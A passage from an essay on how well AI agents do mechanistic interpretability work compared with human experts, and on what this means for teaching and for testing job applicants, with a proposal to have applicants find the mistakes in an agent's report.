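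The agents were good at finding features that responded to the right texts. The best scored 92.9 out of 100, close to the experts' 98.9. But when the researchers used the chosen features to steer the model towards the concept, the best agent scored only 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts. On the underlying scale of 0 to 4, the agent's features improved on the controls by about 1.3 points and the experts' by 2.3. Agents often misread their own measurements. The agents' scores closely followed the general ability of the models they ran on, and stronger models have come out since, so the gap has probably narrowed.

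Giving agents more advanced tools may not solve the problem. ARENA added activation oracles to its course in 2026, but the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) reports that they haven't clearly helped interpretability agents.

Small problems are still useful for practice, but a learner who only reads an agent's answer gets much less out of them than one who tests an explanation.

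The same problem is now a much weaker test of applicants. A correct explanation of a small circuit may show only that the applicant used a good AI agent, and if the circuit is famous, the agent may not have needed to run any experiments. Nanda's task partly avoids this weakness because applicants choose their own question.

A better test might be to give applicants an agent's report, with its code and data, and ask them to find the mistakes. Bai and colleagues show that such reports contain many mistakes. The test would also measure a skill employers want. In MATS's late 2025 interviews, organisations said junior engineers often accept AI-written code uncritically, while experienced ones notice when it is badly designed. The test would be limited because AI can find mistakes too. The checking agent that Bai and colleagues built caught 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers had found,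 plus 51 that the reviewers had missed.
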